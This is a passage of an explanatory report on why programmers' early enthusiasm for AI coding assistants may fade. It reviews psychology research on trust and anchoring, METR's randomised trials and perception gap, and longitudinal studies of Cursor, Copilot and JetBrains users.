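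The control groups in *Algorithm Aversion*, who had seen no errors, chose the model more often than the human, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. *Algorithm Aversion* therefore didn't find that people dislike algorithms in general, though it is often cited as proof that they do. In the first experiment in *Algorithm appreciation*, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the same advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164), and could then revise their guess. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, and those who believed it came from other people moved 30%. The preference also appeared when people predicted romantic attraction and the popularity of songs. The 119 researchers who tried to predict the result for attraction expected the opposite on average.

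Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on the algorithm's accuracy, so the two papers are largely compatible. People start out willing to rely on a machine, then see it fail and turn away from it. People describe a similar sequence with coding assistants. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) adds that the limited research on moment-to-moment trust has found that failures influence it much more strongly than successes do.

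People's initial trust in AI may not be high, though. In experiments on loan decisions, X-ray images and industrial process control, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022, *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*) found that people generally trusted human support more than AI. In the last experiment by Logg and her co-authors, professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Senior programmers may therefore start with a lower opinion of an assistant than beginners do, and be less disappointed later.

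People also differ in how they react to an error. Psychologists have proposed that some people hold a "perfect automation schema", a tendency to think of machines as infallible. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research that split the schema into high expectations and the belief that a machine works either perfectly or not at all. Only the all-or-nothing belief predicted how far trust fell after an error. The idea remains disputed, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note that more recent research has found evidence against it.

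Lost trust can recover. In *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, trust fell after malfunctions and recovered as people kept driving without errors. Clear information beforehand prevented the fall. If the same is true of coding assistants, a lasting low opinion would be most likely among people who stop using one after a failure, because they don't see it work without errors afterward.

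These experiments used aids that gave an answer to accept or reject, whereas a programmer can fix an assistant's code, which could soften the reaction to errors. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. On that basis, a wrong line completion that takes a second to fix should do little damage to trust, while a fault somewhere in an agent's changes to twenty files should do much more.

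### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman used a wheel of fortune to demonstrate anchoring, the influence of a starting value on later estimates. They spun the wheel to get a number between 0 and 100, asked people whether African countries made up a higher or lower percentage of the United Nations, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose number was 10, and 45 in the group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

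People can also supply the anchor themselves. Two groups of students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably worked out the first few steps and adjusted from there, much as a programmer might judge an assistant from its first few results.

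The basic anchoring effect is among the more secure findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the ten that replicated consistently. People who read that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet estimated its height at 11,800 feet on average, while those who read that it is lower than 45,500 feet estimated 34,500.

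Suppose two programmers use the same assistant, which succeeds on 55% of their work in the long run. In the first week, it succeeds 80% of the time for one and 30% for the other. If each then moves their estimate halfway from that first impression to the long-run rate, the lucky programmer estimates 67.5% and the unlucky one 42.5%. A new version then raises the true rate to 75%, and each again moves halfway, to about 71% and 59%. The lucky programmer now looks like an excellent judge of AI progress and the unlucky one like a stubborn sceptic, although both reasoned in the same way. An early success leaves an estimate too high until the tool improves enough to match it, whereas after an early failure the estimate falls further below the true rate with every improvement.

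Anchoring may also explain why people overrate agents on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes seven steps in a row only 48% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel with the same odds. Most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on a single draw with an even chance, because their estimates stayed too close to 90%. Real agents can fix some of their mistakes, so 48% is too low for them, but a user who has only watched single steps succeed is still likely to be too optimistic about the whole job.

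It is much less clear that anchoring makes people cling to an old opinion of a tool. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, which carries no information, a bad week with an assistant is evidence. A sensible person gives it some weight even after a good week, so changing an opinion slowly is not in itself an error.

The closest experimental parallel gives the theory little support. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, researchers asked one group of reviewers to score a flawed version of a scientific paper, then gave them a corrected version and let them revise their scores. A control group saw only the corrected version. The flaw lowered the initial scores, but the revised scores did not differ significantly from the control group's. Real stakes may matter too, despite what the early experiments found about payment, since *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when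 decisions are hypothetical* reports in its title that price anchors disappeared when the decisions were real. The peer-review result may not carry over to programmers, however, because the reviewers were given the corrected paper, while a programmer who gave up on an assistant has to seek out the new version.

### Costs before gains

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a more hopeful reason for a disappointing period. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they observe that a technology with many uses, such as the computer, raises productivity only after companies have trained people, reorganised their work and designed new products around it. These changes take time and money, but official statistics count little of what they produce as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while companies are making the investment and too high later, when the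 investment generates output that the statistics do count. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in the shape of a J. The three economists estimated that correcting it for computer hardware and software would put American productivity about 16% above the official level at the end of 2017.

Something similar could happen in a team of programmers. Suppose the team spends 10 hours a week for six weeks writing tests, documenting its codebase and learning what to delegate to an agent, and then saves 5 hours a week. It needs another 12 weeks to recover the 60 hours it spent, so a manager who reviews the experiment before week 18 will see a net loss. Kemerer suspected that managers had misjudged CASE tools for a similar reason.

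The J-curve describes economies and companies, so applying it to a programmer's first months with a tool is an analogy. It predicts poor results at the beginning, when enthusiasm is supposed to be highest, so another mechanism, such as demonstrations or novelty, is needed to explain the early excitement. A vendor can also describe any bad result as the bottom of the J, so the theory is useful only to someone who says in advance what the investment is and when it should produce gains. Gains can also come first and drawbacks later, as seems to have happened in projects that adopted the Cursor code editor.

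### Observations that would tell the mechanisms apart

Any of these mechanisms can lead a programmer to say "it was better at the start", but the other evidence a researcher should find is different for each.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Overall success falls but stays level within each kind of task | Success falls on tasks of the same kind |
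| Selected demonstrations | Disappointment comes at first use, mainly among people who saw the demonstrations | People who saw complete, unselected results are just as disappointed |
| Novelty | Enthusiasm fades with time since a person's first use | Early and late starters cool on the same date |
| Ease mistaken for speed | Time estimates follow effort and stay wrong until someone measures | Estimates match the clock even when the work feels easy |
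| Unmet expectations | The same results please some users and disappoint others, depending on what they expected | Earlier expectations don't predict satisfaction |
| Loss of trust after errors | Opinion drops after a visible failure by more than the record justifies | Opinion follows the success rate |
| Anchoring | People with different first results still disagree after seeing the same later ones | Their estimates converge |
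| Costs before gains | Output dips during the set-up work and later passes its old level | Output stays low long after the set-up work ends |

The simplest test is to rerun a few of the original tasks. If the tool still succeeds on them as often as before, it probably hasn't become worse, and the cause is either the new tasks or the user. With a log of each task's type and duration, the programmer could then check whether harder work explains the fall. Most programmers who complain about an assistant have no such log, so their accounts usually fit several rows of the table.

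Anchoring and loss of trust are harder to separate, because a bad early experience could lower someone's opinion of a tool through either. A researcher could show two groups the same twenty tasks with the same recorded results, starting one group with the successes and the other with the failures. If anchoring dominates, the group that saw the failures first will rate the tool lower at the end. If a visible failure mainly damages the trust that people have built up by then, the group that saw the failures last will rate it lower.

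## Controlled experiments on what developers expected and what happened

A programmer who finishes a job with an assistant doesn't learn how long it would have taken without one, but a randomised experiment can provide that comparison. In trials since 2022, the effect of using AI has ranged from cutting the time by more than half to adding about a fifth. The tools, tasks, participants and ways of counting output all changed over those years, so the figures don't form a trend.

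### The early trials of Copilot

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. Butler, Suh and colleagues add in *Dear Diary* that 95 professionals took part in the spring of 2022, and that the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people finished. Three of the four researchers who ran the experiment worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

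The choice of task probably helped Copilot a great deal. A basic server is small and new, so nobody has to fit it into older code, and the programmers could check theirs with automatic tests. Copilot's training data probably also included many similar servers. A programmer who first tried Copilot on such a task in 2022 could have formed a high opinion of it that was accurate for small servers. *How much does AI impact development speed* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a company that also used an artificial task and found developers about 21% faster with AI.

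Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work instead, in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers access to Copilot, which then mainly suggested code completions. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%.

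This range is wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore had to infer the effect on users by comparing everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. If half of the developers offered Copilot use it, and the whole group completes 10% more tasks, the gain among users must be about 20%. Any random error in the 10% also doubles. Microsoft also ended its trial early, because developers in the comparison group had heard about AI assistants and wanted one.

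The 26% also depends on what counts as a task. Cui and colleagues counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are added to the project. They argue that habits within a company keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. But a developer who splits one large change into two doubles the count without doing more work, and random assignment can't prevent this if the assistant itself changes how people divide up their work. Other measures gave different results. Users of the assistant saved about 14% more small changes, a difference that could be due to chance, and compiled their code 38% more often, which could mean more progress or more trial and error.

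### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, criticised earlier trials for using artificial tasks or measures of output that an assistant can inflate. Their own trial, run by METR between February and June 2025, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and had made about 1,500 changes each. A typical project was ten years old, had more than a million lines of code and had high standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

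The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as faults to fix and features to add, and split longer jobs into pieces of up to two hours where possible.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, submitted it for the project's normal review, and reported the time spent before and after the review.

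When the coin flip permitted AI, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. Because each task had its own coin flip, METR could compare each developer's work with AI to their work without it. The tasks existed before the coin flip, so developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into two.

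The developers completed 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. Those 136 tasks took 19% longer than they would have without AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks chosen by coin flip to allow AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

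### The perception gap

Before the trial, METR also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. It gave them a detailed description of the study and paid them based on their accuracy. The table applies each estimate to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, before | 39% less | 37 minutes |
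| Machine learning experts, before | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers, before | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers, afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The perception gap was therefore 39 percentage points, or about 23 minutes per hour of work. The measured slowdown is uncertain, but there is a gap at every value in its range. Even if AI added only 2% to the time taken, the developers who thought it had saved them 20% were wrong by 22 points.

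These developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, but were wrong about whether AI would shorten them. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They had little opportunity to discover their mistake, because nobody did the same task with and without AI.

The developers clearly overestimated AI at first, as the pattern predicts, but they showed almost no disappointment later. After months in which AI had, on average, slowed them down, they lowered their estimate of the time it saved only from 24% to 20%, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People who overrate a tool may not become disappointed with it, even on hard work, if they never measure how long the work takes.

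### Why AI may have slowed these developers down

The developers were free to ignore the AI whenever it hindered them, so being allowed to use it shouldn't have slowed them down. The simplest explanation for the slowdown is that they thought the AI was helping. Becker and colleagues identify five likely causes among 20 candidates, and over-optimism is one of them.

Two others concern the developers' knowledge. They knew their projects so well that AI had less to add, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with. Much of what they knew was also not written down. One developer said the model had no information showing that a particular odd line had to stay so that the program would still work with older data. AI did better on unfamiliar tasks. A developer who was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time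 thought the task would have taken another three hours without AI.

The other two likely causes are the size and complexity of the projects and the unreliability of the AI. Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. Three-quarters read every line of AI-written code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. On a task that took 119 minutes instead of 100, that would be about 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. They also spent time writing prompts, but spent less time writing code and searching for information than they did without AI.

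The evidence was unclear for nine of the candidate explanations. One was that developers had traded speed for ease, which would fit the idea that people mistake easy work for fast work. But their accounts conflicted. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another noticed no difference. Developers may also have done more than the task required when they could use AI. They wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but chance could explain that difference, and extra code isn't always useful.

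Becker and colleagues found evidence against the other six possible causes, including outdated models and cheating. They warn that the trial was too small to settle any of these questions by comparing subgroups, so their list of causes is much less certain than the slowdown.

### Objections to the trial and replies

Having each developer complete many tasks, some with AI and some without, compensates for some of the limits of a small sample, but it doesn't make 16 open-source developers representative of programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumes that the effect of AI varies between studies about as much as effects do in medical or economic trials. On that basis, it estimates only a 66% to 79% probability that AI slows developers down on average across studies like this one. Under one set of assumptions, the average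 effect could be anything from 55% less time to almost three times as long.

However, the reanalysis lowers the estimate for METR's own participants by only one or two percentage points. It weakens claims about other developers, but those claims were never well supported. Its wide range also comes mostly from an assumption about how much studies vary, which nobody can learn from a single study.

Another worry is that the developers reported their own times. But they believed AI was speeding them up, so careless reporting would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one. Other ways of measuring the outcome gave similar results.

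The objection about familiar codebases is largely correct, and Becker and colleagues make it themselves. They say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in code the developer doesn't know. The slowdown doesn't contradict the finding of Peng and colleagues, because an assistant can be very helpful with a new server and still slow down someone who has maintained the same program for five years.

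The most disputed objection is that the developers lacked practice with the tools. Willison, in his post on *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, suspected that the trial mainly captured developers at the start of a steep learning curve. More than half of the developers had never used Cursor, and the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. Nate Rush, who co-led the study, replied that participants in earlier trials that found speed-ups had no more experience than these developers. More than 90% of the developers in this study had already used language models, and the expert forecasters knew how much experience they had and still expected large gains.

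The data mostly support Rush. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. But Rush conceded that some skills may take hundreds of hours to acquire, and the trial doesn't rule that out. The result from one experienced developer isn't enough to show it, since that person may have had tasks that suited AI.

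### The follow-up and the developers who stayed away

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. The method was the same, but METR paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

AI changed the time the ten returning developers took by an estimated −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new developers, the estimate was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both estimates are speed-ups, but both intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned that people were citing the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, considered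 their data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI, mainly because more developers were refusing to work without it.

METR (2026) found that between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. This distorts the result even though the submitted tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

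For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, so all ten take 70 hours instead of 100, a saving of 30%. But the developer keeps the four tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, because the coin flip could require doing them by hand, at ten hours each. The trial then covers only the other six tasks and measures a saving of 10%.

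A trial also underestimates the time saved when developers who would benefit more from AI decline to take part. Suppose a second developer also has 100 hours of work, and AI would halve the time for all of it. The true saving for the two together is 40%, but if the second developer refuses to join, the trial still measures 10%.

Some of the developers who did take part were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people tend to give up on the longest tasks, the average time recorded without AI is too short, which makes the time saved by AI look even smaller.

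This reasoning assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its participants were wrong about whether AI saved them time. But someone can overrate AI in general and still know which tasks suit it best. METR thinks the biases affect a minority of developers and tasks, and that its estimates are probably below the true effect. It attributes the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, though the lower pay probably contributed. A developer who turns down $50 an hour values the tools, but may value them for making work pleasant rather than fast. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

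Agents also made it harder to measure time. If an agent works for 40 minutes while the developer does something else, and the developer then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the task could count as 50 minutes or as 10. METR's participants found such cases difficult to report. Some also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time could differ in quality.

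METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more. It based this partly on conversations with participants, although such impressions had proved unreliable in its first trial. The measurements also suggest an improvement. If the two estimates are independent, the shift from +19% to −18% in completion time is larger than chance would usually produce, but the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back.

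### How three weeks of use changed beliefs

Butler and colleagues studied how developers' opinions change when they start using Copilot at a large software company with a codebase of more than a billion lines, where few developers used the tool at the time. They randomly assigned developers new to Copilot either to receive it for three weeks or to continue without it. A third group already used Copilot and kept using it. Participants answered the same questions about their beliefs at the start and end, and kept short diaries about their working days. The final analysis covered 106 people, including 35 new users and 29 in the comparison group.

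In the first survey, 44% of developers without Copilot experience thought AI coding tools were useful in their job, compared with 86% of those with experience. Three weeks of use raised the new users' average agreement that the tools were useful from 2.93 to 3.51, and their agreement that they liked using them from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Their agreement that the tools generate correct code rose from 2.71 to 3.0, a change just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

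These answers are consistent, because a developer can find an assistant useful without relying on its code. Many participants used Copilot instead of a web search, or to draft comments and documentation, where mistakes are easy to spot. One wrote that some of its wrong suggestions had still helped them find a different approach. Participants' satisfaction depended somewhat more on whether they liked the tool and found it useful than on whether they trusted it.

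The new users' opinions rose at first, whereas the pattern of enthusiasm and disappointment would have them start high and fall. But novelty could explain a rise over three weeks, and the study doesn't show what the same people thought six months later. About a quarter of the people who received Copilot never used any AI tool, and about a quarter of the comparison group tried one anyway. Butler and colleagues left these people out, which weakened the randomisation because the remaining new users were those willing to try an AI tool, who may have been easier to please.

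The company's records showed no significant change in how much code the new users wrote, how many pull requests they made or how long they spent programming. That doesn't prove they were wrong to find Copilot useful. The groups were small and some participants hardly programmed during the three weeks, so a modest gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Comparing one year with the next

METR's two trials come closest to tracking the same effect over time, but even they can't isolate the improvement in the tools, because the pay, the projects and the developers' willingness to take part also changed between them. By the time METR published the second trial in February 2026, many developers had switched to better agents than those available when the trial began. The 19% slowdown is a good measurement of how early-2025 tools affected 16 experts, but it is weak evidence about the agents of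 late 2026.

The LessWrong post *Cyborg evals* argues that the "without AI" baseline changes too, because engineers who are used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before language models. If so, the measured benefit of AI can grow even when the tools stay the same. If a task takes an engineer eight hours by hand and four with AI, the saving is 50%. If the same engineer later needs ten hours by hand and still needs four with AI, the saving rises to 60%. Rush had similarly suggested in his reply to Willison that more experience with AI might produce a larger speed-up by making people worse at working alone.

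METR's November 2026 pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. It avoids some of these problems because nobody had to work without AI and METR counted only the hours in which a person was actively working. METR can therefore attribute the 1.8-fold speed-up to the newer model more confidently than it could attribute any effect to the tools in the second trial. Even if nobody is willing to work without AI, repeating this comparison for each new model, on a wider set of tasks, would show whether the tools keep improving.

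Another LessWrong post, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests estimating, rather than measuring, how long a task would have taken someone without AI, then timing a person doing it with the latest AI. The post estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI would cost around $10,000. This is cheap enough to do regularly, but half of the comparison would rest on judgment, and the forecasters in METR's first trial showed how wrong such judgments can be.

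Another limitation of fixed tasks is that people use a better tool for different things. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, distinguish the effect of AI on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. Imagine that AI makes a developer's usual repairs 20% faster and cuts the time needed to build a custom dashboard from 20 hours to one. The developer starts building dashboards, which nobody had previously thought were worth 20 hours. The value of the developer's work therefore rises by much less than twentyfold, though it may rise by more than the faster repairs alone would suggest. For this reason, METR expects in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) that measurements on old tasks will understate the benefit, if the time savings they use are representative.

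It is unknown whether the perception gap has narrowed since 2025. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 typically thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR had no measurements to compare with their answers.

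## Developers and projects followed over months and years

Researchers have to follow the same projects or people for months to learn whether an AI tool's benefit lasts and whether people still like the tool half a year later. A trial that times single tasks can't show either. Researchers can rarely assign people at random to work with or without AI for that long, so they need other ways to estimate what would have happened without it.

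### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used difference-in-differences to compare open-source projects whose developers had started using Cursor with similar projects. Cursor is the editor that most participants in METR's first trial used.

The method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Suppose a project goes from 1,000 new lines of code a month to 1,500 after adopting Cursor, while a similar project without Cursor goes from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months. The first project's output rose by 500 lines a month, but about 200 of those would probably have been added without Cursor, so the estimated effect is 300 lines a month. Comparing the project only with its own past would attribute all 500 lines to Cursor.

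The estimate is reliable only if both groups of projects would have changed by the same amount without Cursor. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups followed parallel trends before adoption. The study found no evidence that those earlier trends differed.

He and colleagues dated each project's adoption of Cursor by looking for the file in which developers can store standing instructions for its AI alongside their code. They found 806 suitable projects on GitHub, which hosts open-source code, after excluding those with fewer than ten stars (roughly the site's equivalent of likes). Most had added the file between August 2024 and March 2025, and the median project had three contributors. For comparison, the researchers selected 1,380 projects that never added the file, used the same programming languages, and seemed about as likely to adopt Cursor based on their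 past activity.

The researchers tracked all the projects month by month until August 2025. The table shows the average change after a project adopted Cursor, compared with what the researchers' model predicted without it. A commit is a saved set of changes. The warnings come from a program that scans code for possible faults, security problems and parts that will be hard to maintain. Complexity is a score for how hard the code is to understand.

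| Measure | Average change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The paper's discussion gives the rise in complexity as 25%, but the results themselves show about 42%.

Almost all the extra output came at the start. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, and made 55% more commits. In the second month they still made about 15% more commits, but after that they showed no significant gain. Warnings and complexity stayed high. A developer who judged Cursor by the first month would therefore have overestimated its longer-term effect on output.

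### Why the extra output faded

One possible explanation is that the code became harder to work on. Developers who add a lot of code quickly later have to read it, fix it and fit new features around it. He et al. tested this with a second model, which estimates how a project's complexity and warnings in one month affect the lines added in the next, and found that both slowed later work.

The effect is too small to explain the whole decline, though. In that model, Cursor by itself raises the number of lines added by 184%. Cancelling this out would take roughly a threefold increase in complexity or a fivefold increase in warnings, but measured complexity rose only 42% and warnings only 30%. By the model's coefficient, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the next month's added lines by about a fifth. He and colleagues also doubt that complexity alone made the gain disappear.

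Larger projects have more warnings, and once the second model accounts for a project's size, the rise in warnings with Cursor is no longer significant. Cursor still raises complexity by about 9%. So the adopters' code doesn't seem to have had more faults per line, but there was more of it, and it was somewhat harder to follow.

The other explanation is what He and colleagues call an "excitement-frustration-abandonment cycle". Developers first try Cursor on work that suits it, such as quick prototypes. Then they meet its limits on intricate logic or unfamiliar code, get tired of checking the code it writes, and use it less or stop. This closely matches the pattern of enthusiasm and disappointment, and would explain why output returned to its old level instead of growing more slowly.

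The researchers infer that at least part of the gain probably disappeared in some months because developers had stopped using Cursor. Their main evidence is that output remained higher in months when developers changed the Cursor settings file, which suggests they were still using the tool.

That inference is plausible but weakly supported. Developers can change the settings file only in months when they work on the project, so those months tend to be busier. He and colleagues repeated their analysis using only months with at least ten commits, and the early gain still faded, so a minimum level of activity can't be the whole explanation. But causation could also run the other way, because a developer doing a lot of work with Cursor has more reason to adjust its instructions than one making only small repairs. Nobody asked the developers whether they had become frustrated or had stopped using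 Cursor.

Another possibility is that a developer sets up Cursor because a burst of work is about to begin, such as a new version or a long-postponed feature. Output would then jump in the month of adoption and return to normal when the work was finished, even if Cursor had contributed little. Matching projects on their past activity can't rule this out, because comparison projects with similar histories may have different plans. A burst of work would explain the lasting rise in complexity less easily, though a large new feature could raise complexity too.

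The study is weaker evidence about companies. Volunteers on an open-source project can drop a tool as soon as it annoys them, while an employee may have to keep using it, and a company may have reviewers who catch needless complexity. Many of the comparison projects probably used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so the figures measure the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers were already using. Cursor's agent did not become the default mode until February 2025, near the end of the adoption period. The study is a good guide to the tools of that time, but the decline after two months may not apply to the much stronger agents of late 2026.

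### What editors recorded and what developers noticed

Projects can change because different people join them, so it also helps to look at individual developers. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from October 2022 to October 2024 for 800 people who used code editors made by the software company JetBrains. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 other developers who used AI about how their work had changed.

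The trends in the table are average monthly changes in each activity. For example, the AI users typed an average of 587 more characters each month than the month before.

| Activity in the logs | Trend, AI users | Trend, non-users | Closest answers in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edit more, 50% no change |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switch context more, 21% less, 53% no change |
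| Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% use more outside code, 19% less, 44% no change |
| Debugging sessions | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% better code quality, 10% worse |

The AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for the non-users. That fits with people writing more and discarding more when they have an assistant. But typing is a questionable measure of productivity here, because the assistant is supposed to do some of it. The AI users were also more active to begin with, so their activity may have grown faster even without AI.

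Sergeyuk and colleagues stress that developers seem not to notice some of these changes. The logs and survey data came from different people, so the difference between them is a reason for caution about self-reports but isn't a perception gap like the one in METR's trials. Some of the changes were also easy to miss. For example, the monthly number of window switches grew by 6.4 each month, which after two years amounts to only about five more a day.

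The logs are little help in studying disappointment, because the researchers counted people as AI users only if they had used the assistant every month for half a year. That excludes anyone who tried it and gave up. The researchers also fitted a single straight line to the two years of data, so their analysis can't show a burst of activity after adoption like the one in the Cursor projects.

In JetBrains's survey of 62 developers, 61% said they relied on AI more than when they first adopted it, and 15% said they relied on it less. One developer who had stopped using AI described in an interview "a lot of time wasted trying to craft the right prompt". This experience fits the pattern, but it seems to have been a minority one even then. However, JetBrains had invited people who had previously said they used AI, and only about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

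### Students before and after a real project

Surveying the same people more than once can show whether their opinions change. In a study by Shah and colleagues, students attended a lecture on Copilot and then used it for ten days on a large codebase. Whether their opinions changed depended heavily on which question they were asked.

When the researchers asked the students directly whether their trust had changed, the answers were significantly less favourable after the project than after the lecture, which looks like disappointment after harder use. But the students also rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 5, and none of these ratings fell during the project. Overall trust rose slightly, and agreement that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person could produce rose from 2.86 to 3.14, the only significant change in the ratings during the ten days.

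The two sets of answers are compatible because slightly more students gained trust during the project than lost it. A newspaper could accurately report either that a third of students had lost trust in Copilot or that average trust had reached its highest level.

The students' reasons also suggest that they were learning where Copilot worked, not just losing trust in it. After the project, 37% wrote that Copilot needed a competent programmer, usually because they had to do part of the task themselves. Over half of those whose trust had fallen made this point, but so did 29% of those whose trust had risen. One student found that Copilot designed the feature well but "can't handle the edge cases".

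Similar shares of students lost trust in Copilot whether they were new to it (34%) or had used it before (39%). If novelty had caused the loss, it should have been more common among newcomers. But with about 35 students in each group, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference, and the experienced students had mostly used Copilot for small tasks, so using it on a large codebase was new to them too.

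### Professional engineers six months apart

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, asked professional engineers similar questions in October 2024 and April 2025. All were using AI assistants when they answered. The first questionnaire had 158 eligible participants and the second had 101, 95 of whom completed both.

On both occasions, 84% said AI had improved their productivity. Of the 95 who answered twice, 77% gave the same rating, 14% gave a lower one and 9% a higher one. Nobody who started out positive or neutral later said AI had made them less productive. These results make a general collapse of opinion after a few months of use unlikely.

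Engineers' ratings of their productivity moved towards the middle between October and April. About 35% of those who had called it "much better" in October chose a lower rating in April, while 38% of those who had seen no change now reported an improvement. By comparison, 15% of those who had called it "somewhat better" changed their answer in either direction. Some decline at the top was to be expected, because the scale had no higher rating and an unusually good month is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one.

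The share of engineers in Vella and Blincoe's study who said AI had made at least one of three parts of their work experience worse rose from 14% to 27%, or from about 13 people to 25. The three parts were how quickly they got feedback on their work, how much mental effort the work took, and how well they could concentrate without interruption. Concentration was the most common complaint. One engineer wrote that using AI "does break the flow, but still speeds up the overall process".

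The numbers are small, and the average ratings for concentration and mental effort did not fall significantly when the researchers looked at each separately, while the rating for feedback improved significantly. Still, the result shows why asking only whether people like a tool can be misleading. An engineer may find an assistant as productive as ever but enjoy the working day less, and changes in the two were not significantly related in this group. Someone who praised an assistant in October and complains about it in April hasn't necessarily decided that it is less useful.

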